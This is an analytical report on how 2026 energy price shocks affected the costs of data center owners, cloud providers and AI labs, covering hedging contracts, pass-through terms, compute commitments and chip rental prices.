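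Suppose electricity is 10 percent of a company's costs. The company buys 30 percent of its power at floating prices, which follow the market, and the rest at fixed prices. It recovers half of any increase from its customers. If market power prices rise 50 percent, the company's costs after that recovery rise by 10% × 30% × 50% × 50% = 0.75 percent. If it bought all its power at floating prices and recovered nothing from customers, its costs would rise by 5 percent.

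Because the terms multiply, a price spike costs a company almost nothing if any one of them is close to zero. This happens when the company has fixed the price of all its power or when its customers reimburse the whole bill.

The formula uses the price the company pays for delivered power, which moves by a smaller percentage than the wholesale price. The American data center in Epoch AI's cost estimate pays 8.34 cents per kWh, while US wholesale power averages about 5.2 cents this year. A 50 percent rise in the wholesale price would add 2.6 cents, or 31 percent, to the delivered price.

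A small cost increase can hurt a company with thin profit margins. A 0.75 percent rise in costs reduces profit by about 14 percent at a company that keeps 5 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, but by about 1 percent at one that keeps 40 cents.

### Contracts that fix the price

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a generator, usually at a set price. If a company has agreed to pay a wind farm $40 per MWh and the market price rises from $40 to $60, the company still pays $40. The wind farm gives up some extra income, but its costs stay the same because it burns no fuel. A gas plant that sold power at a set price would earn the same income while paying more for gas, so its owner may insist on a price that follows the price of gas, which gives the buyer little protection against a fuel shock.

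Some power purchase agreements are purely financial. The data center's owner buys power from the local grid, and the generator sells to its own grid. The two companies settle the difference between the set price and the market price at the generator's location. If the set price is $40 per MWh and that market price rises to $60, the generator pays the data center's owner $20 per MWh, which offsets the higher grid bill.

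A financial contract for power in another region protects a data center owner only if prices in the two places move together, and in July 2026 they did not. Texas power stayed cheap while energy in PJM, the grid that serves northern Virginia, averaged $87 per MWh. A Virginia owner with a financial contract for Texas wind power would have paid the high PJM price and received little or nothing to offset it. Data centers also run all night, so an owner with a solar contract still has to buy electricity after sunset, when it is often most expensive.

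Smaller users more often sign a fixed-price retail contract with an electricity supplier, typically for one to three years. The supplier bears the price risk and charges for it. But a "fixed" price may cover only the energy itself, in which case the customer pays any increase in other charges. In PJM, capacity charges rose by about $11 per MWh in a year, so a customer with such a contract could have paid that much more even if its energy price stayed the same.

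An owner can also buy power at the market price and hedge it separately. In a typical hedge, a bank or energy trader pays the owner when the market price is above an agreed level, and the owner pays when it is below. The owner gives up the benefit of cheap power in exchange for a predictable bill.

All of these contracts expire, so a price shock that lasts for years gradually raises costs even for a well-hedged company, though a short spike may never affect it. An owner who bought a hedge in 2025 for power in 2026 locked in a pre-war price, but one who bought in October 2026 for 2027 got a price based on what traders expected by then. A European data center's power bills for 2027 may therefore reflect the war's effect better than its bills for 2026.

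### Regulated rates

In parts of the United States, including much of the Southeast, a single regulated utility owns the power plants and charges rates that state officials approve. These rates often include a fuel adjustment, which passes changes in the utility's fuel costs on to customers, usually after some months. These customers bear fuel risk, but less than customers who pay a market price.

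Suppose the price of gas rises 50 percent from $3.48 per MMBtu. An efficient gas plant spends about $12 more on fuel for each MWh. In an auction market where that plant is marginal, every MWh costs $12 more, including those from nuclear plants and wind farms. A regulated utility that gets 40 percent of its power from gas has to recover the $12 on only that 40 percent, which comes to about $5 per MWh spread over all its customers.

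### Two landlords with opposite contracts

Equinix and Digital Realty own data centers and rent space, power and cooling to companies that mostly bring their own computers. Electricity is a large part of their costs, so they seem to be among the companies most at risk when power prices rise.

Olivier Leonetti, Equinix's chief financial officer, told investors on the *EQIX Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had hedged more than 90 percent of its energy costs for 2026 and expected "minimal impact" even if prices stayed high. If electricity were half of Equinix's budget, a 70 percent rise in power prices would increase the budget by 35 percent without hedges, but by no more than 3.5 percent with them.

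The hedges also protect Equinix's customers. According to a summary of the call by VectorShift (2026), chief executive Adaire Fox-Martin said the hedges let the company keep its current prices and that customers were not cutting back.

Equinix's results for the first half of the year are consistent with this. Its utilities expense rose from a year earlier by $26 million in the Americas, $19 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and $13 million in Asia-Pacific (Equinix, 2026). The total increase of $58 million is about 1 percent of its revenue for the period. The largest increase was in the Americas, where the war barely affected gas prices, and part of that increase came from higher usage.

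The timing also suggests causes other than the war. In the Americas, about $12 million of the increase came in the first quarter, which included only one month of fighting, and $14 million came in the second. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, costs rose by about $8 million in the first quarter and $11 million in the second, which Equinix attributed mainly to the cost of renewable energy. Equinix had also reported rising power costs before the war, in a risk statement that appears in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. However, these results end in June, before the steepest rise in European prices.

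Digital Realty's customers reimburse about 90 percent of its utility expense, its chief financial officer, Matthew Mercier, said on the *DLR Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The rest comes mostly from smaller customers. The company had hedged most of these customers' electricity through 2026 and beyond, and most of their contracts let the company adjust its prices.

Equinix and Digital Realty gave investors much the same reassurance, but the implications for their customers differ. A company renting from Equinix could expect a stable price in 2026, while a large Digital Realty customer pays the higher power bill itself unless it has its own hedge. Mercier acknowledged that rising costs might affect many customers directly or indirectly.

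Many of the largest customers are hyperscalers. In the first quarter, Digital Realty signed its largest lease ever, with an unnamed hyperscaler, for 200 megawatts of AI inference capacity in Charlotte, North Carolina. If the hyperscaler reimburses Digital Realty for power, as large customers usually do, and runs its chips as hard as Epoch AI assumes, it will pay the full increase when power prices rise, about $14 million a year for each extra cent per kWh.

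### CoreWeave

CoreWeave has less protection than the landlords. It owns the chips but leases most of its buildings, and it sells computing power to AI labs and other technology companies. In its first-quarter filing, CoreWeave (2026) warned that higher power costs would harm its business. It uses power purchase agreements to hedge against some price changes but gives "no guarantee that they will work as intended". It also expects to sign long-term power contracts for some new sites before it has customers for them, fixing the price of power it might not be able to use.

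Companies list almost every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning alone is weak evidence. CoreWeave's accounts show that it spent about $85 million more on utilities and power than a year earlier, which it attributed to new and expanded data centers. Its total operating expenses rose by $1,213 million, so power made up 7 percent of the increase. That matches Epoch AI's estimate of electricity's share of a hyperscaler's costs. Rent rose by about $249 million, and depreciation, mostly on servers and networking equipment, rose by about $642 million.

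Interest is a much larger expense than electricity. In the third quarter, CoreWeave had $3.661 billion of revenue, $846 million of net interest expense and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The company had 1.5 gigawatts of active power at the end of June. On Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity for that much capacity costs about $220 million a quarter, roughly one-fourth of CoreWeave's net interest expense.

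Without hedges or pass-through, doubling the price of that electricity would still have made the quarterly loss about 30 percent larger. Interest rates matter too, as commentators worried about the cost of debt suspected. CoreWeave estimated in the spring that a one-percentage-point rise in rates would add about $32 million to its quarterly interest expense. It had roughly 1 gigawatt of active power at the time, so $32 million would have covered a rise of about a fifth in the price of all its electricity.

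CoreWeave, however, was in a strong position to raise prices. It raised them by about 25 percent in July and also passed on higher component costs, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026). Its capacity was almost sold out, and several customers wanted each new chip. Electricity could not have justified such a large increase. If power is 7 percent of costs, its price would have to more than quadruple to raise total costs by 25 percent. A company that can raise prices that much because chips are scarce could quite easily recover a higher power bill from new customers, but whether it could do so under existing contracts depends on their terms.

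### The hyperscalers

Electricity is a small part of what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spend on AI, because they also pay for chips and buildings, whether they own the buildings or rent them. This year's rise in US wholesale power prices adds only about 0.4 percent to the total cost of a data center like the one in Epoch AI's estimate, even without fixed-price contracts. In PJM, energy cost about $21 more per MWh in the first half of the year than in the same months of 2025. That would add 1.7 percent to the total cost, but the war caused little of the increase.

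The war could have cost hyperscalers more in Europe. But even if a hyperscaler had a tenth of its computing in Germany, where unhedged costs rose 7 to 8 percent this autumn, its average cost would have risen by only 0.7 to 0.8 percent.

Meta's expenses in the first quarter of 2026 were $33.4 billion, 35 percent more than a year earlier. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, attributed the growth mainly to infrastructure and employee pay. Within infrastructure, Li listed depreciation, data center operating costs and computing power rented from other companies. Operating costs include electricity, but Li gave no separate figure for it there. Meta also raised its forecast for capital spending, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said most of that increase came from component prices, particularly memory.

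Meta could easily have paid a higher power bill. It made an operating profit of $22.9 billion in the quarter, or 41 percent of its revenue. If its data centers use an average of 3 gigawatts, which is a guess, a rise of $10 per MWh would cost it about $260 million a year, or 0.3 percent of a year's operating profit at that quarter's rate.

Amazon passed on higher energy costs in its delivery business in 2026 through a 3.5 percent fuel and logistics surcharge (Fortune, 2026). The surcharge took effect on 17 April for merchants who pay Amazon to store and ship their goods (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Delivery vehicles burn diesel and gasoline, which the war made more expensive everywhere, so the surcharge is not evidence that cloud computing became more expensive to provide.

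Drone strikes damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March. Unlike higher power prices, such strikes can destroy servers and interrupt service. Amazon told customers to move their computing out of the region, according to Memorandum's *How The Iran Conflict Is Threatening AI’s Power Grid*. The Information judged that the largest technology companies were more vulnerable through their presence in the Middle East than through turmoil in financial markets.

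### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On 4 March 2026, the day Iran declared the Strait of Hormuz closed, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge at the White House to keep their data centers from raising household electricity bills. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) confirms that they signed four days after the war began, not "just days before the strikes", as Memorandum wrote. The mistake may come from President Trump's State of the Union address on 24 February, which, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, previewed the pledge.

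The companies promised to negotiate separate rates, pay for grid upgrades, and "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers. They also agreed to pay for the power and equipment whether or not they use the electricity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) adds a promise to make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies.

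The pledge is voluntary, and people disagreed about how much it would change. *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026) reported that energy market experts doubted the pledge would protect consumers. The Information called the event "little more than a publicity stunt", partly because Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already taken significant steps to keep consumers' rates low.

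Memorandum argued that the war turned the pledge into "an open-ended financial commitment". But American gas stayed near its 2025 price, and most of what the companies promised to pay for is equipment, such as power plants and transmission lines, whose cost depends much less on the price of fuel. The commitment would be a serious problem if they had promised to pay whatever gas-fired power cost and gas had become expensive.

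The promise to pay for unused electricity is probably the riskier part. Suppose a company agrees to pay $50 per MWh for the full output of a new plant. If demand for AI is lower than expected and the company needs only 60 percent of the power, each MWh it uses effectively costs $83. The contract protects the company from rising power prices but exposes it to the risk of having fewer customers than it planned for.

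The pledge protects American households, not the companies' customers. A hyperscaler that pays more for electricity can still charge an AI lab or another business more for computing power if its contracts allow.

### Whether owning a power plant helps

Owning a power plant lowers a company's exposure to fuel prices only if the plant burns no fuel or the company has fixed the fuel's price. Wind, solar and battery projects cost a lot to build, but a war in the Gulf does not make their power more expensive once they are running. Nuclear plants use fuel, but not gas or oil. The Information reported that the companies that signed the pledge were choosing solar, wind and batteries because they were the cheapest and most readily available sources of power.

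Companies with such plants can profit from a shock. Under the pledge, they could sell excess power to utilities, according to Newsday, and they would earn more from those sales when prices were high.

A company that powers its data center with an on-site gas turbine takes on the risk of expensive gas instead of expensive grid power. A rise in the gas price affects the grid power price only in the hours when a gas plant sets that price, but a company that makes all its own power from gas pays the higher gas price in every hour.

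Small turbines are also less efficient than the best power plants. If they burn 10 MMBtu per MWh instead of 7, each $1 rise in the gas price adds $10 to the cost of a MWh. For the 1-gigawatt data center in Epoch AI's estimate, that is about $71 million a year, or 0.8 percent of its total cost. If American gas had doubled from $3.48, the total cost would have risen by almost 3 percent.

The best-known example is xAI, SpaceX's AI business, which uses on-site gas turbines to power its data centers. American natural gas was cheaper during the war than in 2025, so the war should not have increased xAI's fuel bill. At 10 MMBtu per MWh and the Henry Hub price, fuel cost about $35 per MWh on average in 2025, and the EIA's October forecast implies about $31 for the last eleven months of 2026.

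Gas was most expensive in January, when Henry Hub was at $7.72 and the gas for on-site power cost $77 per MWh. That was half of PJM's average energy cost for the month, $155. During a storm, though, gas delivered to a particular place can cost far more than at Henry Hub. On-site power also avoids the grid's capacity charges and the penalties for overloaded lines, which added much more to PJM's costs in 2026 than the war did. The owner has to pay for turbines and their maintenance instead, and turbines have been scarce.

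The same strategy would have worked badly in Europe. At €90 per MWh of gas, roughly the middle of October's range, even an efficient plant spends €180 on fuel for each MWh of power. That alone is more than the month's average European spot price of €175, and the owner would also have needed carbon permits. A data center connected to the grid benefited from the hours when wind or nuclear plants set a lower price.

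A company that generates its own power from gas still needs to hedge, but the price it has to fix is mostly that of gas instead of electricity.

### Were the hyperscalers more at risk than the labs?

In the column that The Star reprinted, Olson ranked the hyperscalers as more exposed to the war than the AI labs. The formula provides a test of the electricity part of this claim. The table assumes the delivered price of power rises 50 percent everywhere. The landlords' 50 percent share comes from the spring estimates of operating costs, and the half-hedged hyperscaler is hypothetical.

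| Type of company | Electricity's share of cost | Share at floating prices | Share not passed on | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler with no protection | 7% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Hyperscaler with half its power at fixed prices | 7% | 50% | 100% | 1.75% |
| Landlord with hedges like Equinix's | 50% | 10% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Landlord with pass-through like Digital Realty's | 50% | 100% | 10% | 2.5% |

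The last row overstates the risk because it leaves out Digital Realty's hedges. The landlords' percentages are also shares of a much smaller budget, which excludes their customers' chips.

Olson was right that the owners of data centers usually receive the bill before the labs do. The landlords' contracts slightly strengthen the column's argument, because a hyperscaler can bear the energy costs of buildings it rents as well as those it owns. But Meta also rents computing power from other cloud providers, and whether it pays for their electricity depends on those contracts.

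But a company can receive the bill first without being in financial danger. A price increase much larger than the one most American data centers faced would raise data center costs by 3.5 percent for a hyperscaler with no protection, and Meta's profits could absorb that. The column's ranking also depended on natural gas becoming more expensive, which did not happen in the United States.

Olson's two groups also leave out the neoclouds, which are more plausibly at risk. Electricity makes up roughly the same share of CoreWeave's costs as of a hyperscaler's, but CoreWeave is losing money and owes billions of dollars. If power prices stayed high while chips were not scarce, it would have much less room to absorb the increase and might find it harder to raise its prices. It avoided that situation in 2026 because computing power was scarce.

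## OpenAI, Anthropic and the labs that rent computing power

OpenAI's computing probably uses $1 billion to $2 billion of electricity a year, or about 3 to 5 percent of the company's 2026 revenue. The cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI pay most of that bill first. Higher electricity prices alone therefore cannot put much strain on OpenAI. A fall in demand for AI could, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, and they owe much of that money even if they don't need the computing power.

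### What makes a lab inference-heavy

A lab is inference-heavy if answering requests takes up a large part of its computing power or its budget. The number of users is a poor guide, because some requests need far more computing than others. If 100 million people each send a chatbot ten short messages a day, answering them takes about 340 MWh of electricity a day. The typical estimate for a coding agent is 150 Wh per task, so 2.3 million people who each give an agent one task a day would use about the same amount.

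Whether heavy use is a financial problem depends on who pays for it. OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users in March, most of whom used ChatGPT for free. On 2 December it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). About one user in nine pays if the weekly total is still 900 million, and a smaller share if it has grown.

Anthropic, by contrast, got about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that pay for its models by usage, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). When those customers send more requests, Anthropic's costs and income both rise.

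### OpenAI's finances since March

In March, Olson put OpenAI's annualized revenue, which extends recent sales to a full year, at about $25 billion. By the end of November, that figure had doubled to about $50 billion. But Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that it had barely changed in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's internal target.

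This measure is partly a forecast. OpenAI combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its other products, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Calendar-year revenue matches a year's electricity bill better. OpenAI expects $35 billion for 2026, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*.

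The projected cash burn of $14 billion that Beaufils quoted in March was already too low, since OpenAI had forecast $25 billion in February. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with $567 million at Anthropic.

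OpenAI's cash burn is $20 billion higher than the company forecast in February. Its whole electricity bill is less than a tenth of that, so higher power prices can explain only a small part of the difference. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, and its spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, when the war's second phase pushed oil above $100 again. But 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to enormous contracts for computing power and to the development of hardware, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

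### Two estimates of OpenAI's electricity bill

A billion prompts use 240 MWh of electricity if each uses 0.24 Wh, Google's figure for its median text prompt. That electricity costs about $12,500 at $52 per MWh, the average US wholesale price the EIA expects this year. If OpenAI answers a billion prompts a day, the electricity for them costs less than $5 million a year.

The other way is to start from OpenAI's computing capacity. The company reported about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025, roughly triple the 2024 figure. Running that much all year would use 16.6 million MWh of electricity, which would cost about $865 million at the same price.

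The table adds a third estimate, which treats the 1.9 gigawatts as the computers' maximum power draw and uses Epoch AI's assumptions about load, cooling and the delivered price of power.

| Basis of the estimate | Average power (megawatts) | Electricity cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh | 10 | $4.6 million |
| 1.9 gigawatts at full power, wholesale price | 1,900 | $865 million |
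| 1.9 gigawatts at typical load, delivered price | 1,540 | $1.1 billion |

The second estimate is 190 times the first. Part of the difference comes from the prompt count, which dates from December 2024. But even at three billion messages a day, using Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, chat would need only about 43 megawatts.

Most of the gap has to come from work other than short chat answers. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development. That would leave around 770 megawatts of the third estimate for inference, which also includes long reasoning, images, video, coding agents and requests from other companies' software. If 100 million people each gave an agent one 150-Wh task a day, those tasks would need 625 megawatts. Most subscribers ask for much less than that, but a heavy user can start dozens of such tasks a day. Servers kept idle to handle sudden demand also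 use power.

The capacity estimate is better for judging OpenAI's exposure, because somebody has to pay for all of that electricity whatever the chips are doing. It is probably too low for 2026, since OpenAI has been adding capacity. If OpenAI used an average of 3 gigawatts this year, which is a guess, the electricity would cost $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion, or 4 to 5 percent of revenue. At 1.9 gigawatts, the cost would be about 3 percent of revenue.

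Electricity is also a small cost compared with what OpenAI spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates that 1.9 gigawatts of modern chips and buildings cost their owners about $16 billion a year. OpenAI pays that plus the owners' profit. Its contracts for future computing power are worth about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), or $150 billion a year if spread evenly over five years.

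This year's rise in US wholesale prices, which had little to do with the war, would add roughly $80 million to the bill for 1.9 gigawatts, or 0.2 percent of OpenAI's cash burn. If all of the capacity had been in Germany, and the effect of expensive gas there this autumn had lasted a whole year, the extra cost would have been $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. OpenAI would have noticed that, but it would have been less than 4 percent of this year's cash burn.

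### Anthropic's revenue and computing costs

More is known about Anthropic, because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on 26 October, and amended versions followed in November.

For each dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic paid $2.51 for computing and infrastructure. That ratio had fallen to 48 cents per dollar by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company had revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million that quarter.

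Only part of the computing goes to customers. Kahn reports that the tokens Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026 cost it $2.4 billion to provide, while its revenue was $16.28 billion. If electricity is 7 percent of that $2.4 billion, it is about 1 percent of revenue. The rest of the computing expense, which totaled $8.9 billion, was mostly for research. (Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but that is more than the total and is probably Anthropic's whole research budget.)

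At least for Anthropic's sales, this contradicts Beaufils' claim in March that AI prices do not cover costs. Customers paid nearly seven times what their tokens cost to provide. Anthropic's expenses come close to its revenue because it spends so much developing the next models. OpenAI's position may well be worse, since it has far more free users.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company had spent $5 billion on computing power at short notice, almost as much as its entire computing cost in the second quarter. Doubling the price of electricity would have cost it a few hundred million dollars.

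### Promises to pay for years ahead

A compute commitment is a contract that obliges a lab to pay for computing power for years to come. Reports on the prospectus disagree about how much Anthropic has committed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave the lowest range, $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Parekh and Mowshowitz, 2026) put the total at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reported that the first version of the filing left the total blank and gave separate measures that overlapped, so readers could not simply add them up.

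Anthropic's November filing supplied the missing figure of $900.9 billion, with about half due before 2030 and most of the rest extending through 2045, according to *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September. That is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the company must keep growing or draw on its savings to pay for computing it has already ordered. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its share sale raised about $81 billion more.

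The largest items include about $161 billion for five-year leases of Google's AI chips through the chip company Broadcom, and about $115 billion with Google Cloud. Anthropic can also rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX through 2029, under deals signed between May and October 2026. SpaceX owns the chips, and its AI business runs data centers partly on gas turbines. If Anthropic pays a set price per chip, SpaceX loses money when gas prices rise and keeps the savings when they fall.

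### What fixed commitments protect against

A lab that rents chips at a fixed price is largely protected from rising electricity prices. If power prices double, the provider earns less until the contract ends, unless the contract lets it pass the increase on. In exchange, the lab can't cut its largest cost when customers leave.

The table shows both effects for a made-up lab with $100 of revenue. The lab spends $50 on computing, about the same share of revenue as Anthropic spent in the second quarter, and $40 on everything else. Electricity is 7 percent of the computing cost.

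| What happens | Lab's contract for computing power | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Any | $10.00 |
| Power prices rise 50% | Fixed price | $10.00 |
| Power prices rise 50% | Landlord passes on the whole increase | $8.25 |
| Sales fall 10% | Lab can cut its computing by 10% | $5.00 |
| Sales fall 10% | Lab must pay for all of it | $0.00 |

A fall in sales of less than 2 percent hurts a lab with a fixed commitment to rent computing power as much as a 50 percent rise in power prices hurts a lab without one.

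Anthropic's customers have made few commitments in return. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, Kahn reports, and in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Olson had argued that business contracts would protect the labs' income during the war. Businesses did keep buying, but their contracts did little to require it, so they probably did so because they wanted the product.

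Demand can quickly fall short of expectations, as it has at OpenAI. The company's annualized revenue in November was about $12.5 billion below its target, a shortfall several times its whole electricity bill. Forlini cites a report that attributes the shortfall at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI also faces strong competition from Anthropic and Google. Investors have become more cautious too. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

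OpenAI can still pay its bills. A source familiar with its finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. But in September it was forecasting a total cash outflow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Even if power stays cheap, OpenAI needs much more revenue or investment to meet its commitments.

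### Running their own data centers

Labs have so far leased most of their computing capacity from companies such as Amazon and Google (Worland, 2026, *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*). Anthropic is changing this with a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies build and operate. The first opened this year.

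The strategy lets Anthropic reserve buildings early and order chips later, when it has a better idea of demand. 22V Research (2026) estimates that a building with its power connection costs about $2 billion per gigawatt a year. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for a gigawatt with chips and electricity included. If demand is lower than expected, a lab loses less on an empty building than on one full of chips. OpenAI is pursuing similar plans in Georgia and with the developer SB Energy, according to 22V Research.

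But some of the new sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, and the contracts pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap, Global Data Center Hub reports. Some of the power and data center contracts last 20 years, while the leases for Broadcom's equipment last five. The contracts also contain take-or-pay terms, which oblige Anthropic to pay a minimum amount even if a site stands idle, though it would save the fuel.

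In late September, Anthropic agreed to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion, the Financial Times reported. The generators should arrive over the next two years. The orders give a sense of scale, although EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) notes that the filing does not link the fuel terms to these generators.

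If the generators ran at full power all year and burned 10 MMBtu per MWh, as a small turbine does, they would use about 149 million MMBtu of gas. At $3.48 per MMBtu, the gas would cost around $520 million. Each $1 increase in the gas price would add $149 million, or 0.2 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. At the European price in early December, about $27 per MMBtu, the same gas would cost $4 billion.

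American gas is very unlikely to reach that price soon, but Chatham House argues that exports will tie American prices more closely to world prices. That argument matters much more over 20 years than it did in 2026, because Anthropic will still be paying for gas at these sites in the 2040s. A lab that rents chips for three years can reconsider when its contract ends.

In the "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints" risk section of its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the price of gas could change. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026), the company is more worried about getting enough pipeline capacity to deliver the gas. Anthropic expects more competition for gas and pipelines as other data centers build their own power plants, and warns that transformers, turbines and other electrical equipment can take years to obtain.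 It signed uncapped fuel contracts during the war, so it evidently considers a lack of power a greater danger than high energy prices.

Anthropic has also promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. Where it leases computing capacity in existing data centers, it has said only that it is "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. Electricity capacity costs, rather than fuel costs, could make the promise expensive in a region like PJM.

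Olson's claim that labs face energy costs less directly than data center owners do will become less accurate as these sites open.

### A lab in Europe

Mistral, a French lab that has been building its own computing capacity near Paris, is more likely to suffer the harm that commentators predicted. French wholesale power cost nearly 14 cents per kWh more this autumn than a year earlier, and gas was the largest cause.

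If Mistral had the same costs as Epoch AI's American data center and bought all its power at the daily market price, its computing would have cost about 11 percent more for as long as prices stayed that high. A fixed-price contract would have protected it from the increase, and French nuclear plants can offer long-term ones. A lab that had to sign a new contract in October would have been much worse off.

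Mistral would also find it harder to recover the money than an American lab. If power became expensive in the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all face higher costs and could all raise their prices. When it becomes expensive only in Europe, a European lab that charges more has to compete with American models whose costs have not changed. Customers that need their data to stay in Europe might accept a higher price, although American companies run data centers there too.

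Mistral could instead rent chips in a country with cheaper power. Users would hardly notice the distance, because an answer takes a fraction of a second to cross the Atlantic. But Mistral would still have to pay for the capacity it already had.

### Raising prices and limiting free use

The commentators' last premise was that an AI company can neither absorb higher energy costs nor charge its customers more. A 50 percent rise in the price of electricity would add roughly $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion a year to OpenAI's costs, or 1 to 2 percent of its cash burn, if the companies that rent it computing power passed on the whole increase. To recover that from ChatGPT's 100 million paying users, OpenAI would have to add about 40 to 75 cents a month to the price of each subscription, which is normally $20.

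OpenAI could probably do that without losing many subscribers, but competition makes larger increases difficult. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is gaining customers and that Amazon released an open model in December. Parekh expects OpenAI to use the profit margins in Anthropic's prospectus to decide how far it can undercut its rival. Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut its token prices. That would hurt it more than any plausible rise in its power costs. A 5 percent price cut would cost it $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

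Anthropic has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they promise to spend a minimum amount over several years. These deals make its income more secure but also make it harder to charge those customers more if fuel prices rise.

Limiting free use would save OpenAI little electricity. Someone who sends ten short messages a day, probably more than most people do, uses about 1.2 kWh a year. That electricity costs 10 cents, and if it makes up its usual share of computing costs, the total is about $1.50. If OpenAI has committed to fixed payments for computing, it would still have to pay for the chips.

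Free users now bring in advertising revenue too. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT's ads were earning money at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday spike (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). The lower figure is $2.50 a year for each of 800 million free users. That may pay for ordinary chat, but not for people who generate a lot of images or use long reasoning.

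The best reason to limit free use is a shortage of chips. A lab with more paying requests than it can handle earns money by moving chips from free users to paying ones, whatever electricity costs. When demand is weak, as it was for OpenAI this autumn, limits would leave chips idle and drive away people who see the lab's advertisements and might later subscribe.

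## What else moved the cost and price of inference in 2026

Renting AI chips became much more expensive in 2026, while the average price customers paid per token fell. Energy had little to do with either change. Companies that raised their prices usually cited strong demand. Most of the war's indirect effects on AI were small or had not appeared by December.

### Chip rents

GPU rents were already rising before the war. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing power every month. The price passed $2 in late January and rose another 15 to 20 percent by mid-to-late February, so most of the increase came before the first strikes.

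Rental prices for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips rose most steeply after the war began. The table shows the rental price of one of these chips, the B200, on an index published by the data company Ornn.

| Date in 2026 | B200 rental price per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| 8 November (peak) | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $9.07 |

The spring prices come from the venture capitalist Tunguz, and the November ones from SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

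The price more than doubled in the first two months of the war, but electricity costs don't explain the increase. A Blackwell chip in an American data center uses only about 12 cents of electricity an hour, while the spring increase was $2.64. Electricity would have had to become about 23 times as expensive to account for that, and American power prices hardly reacted to the war.

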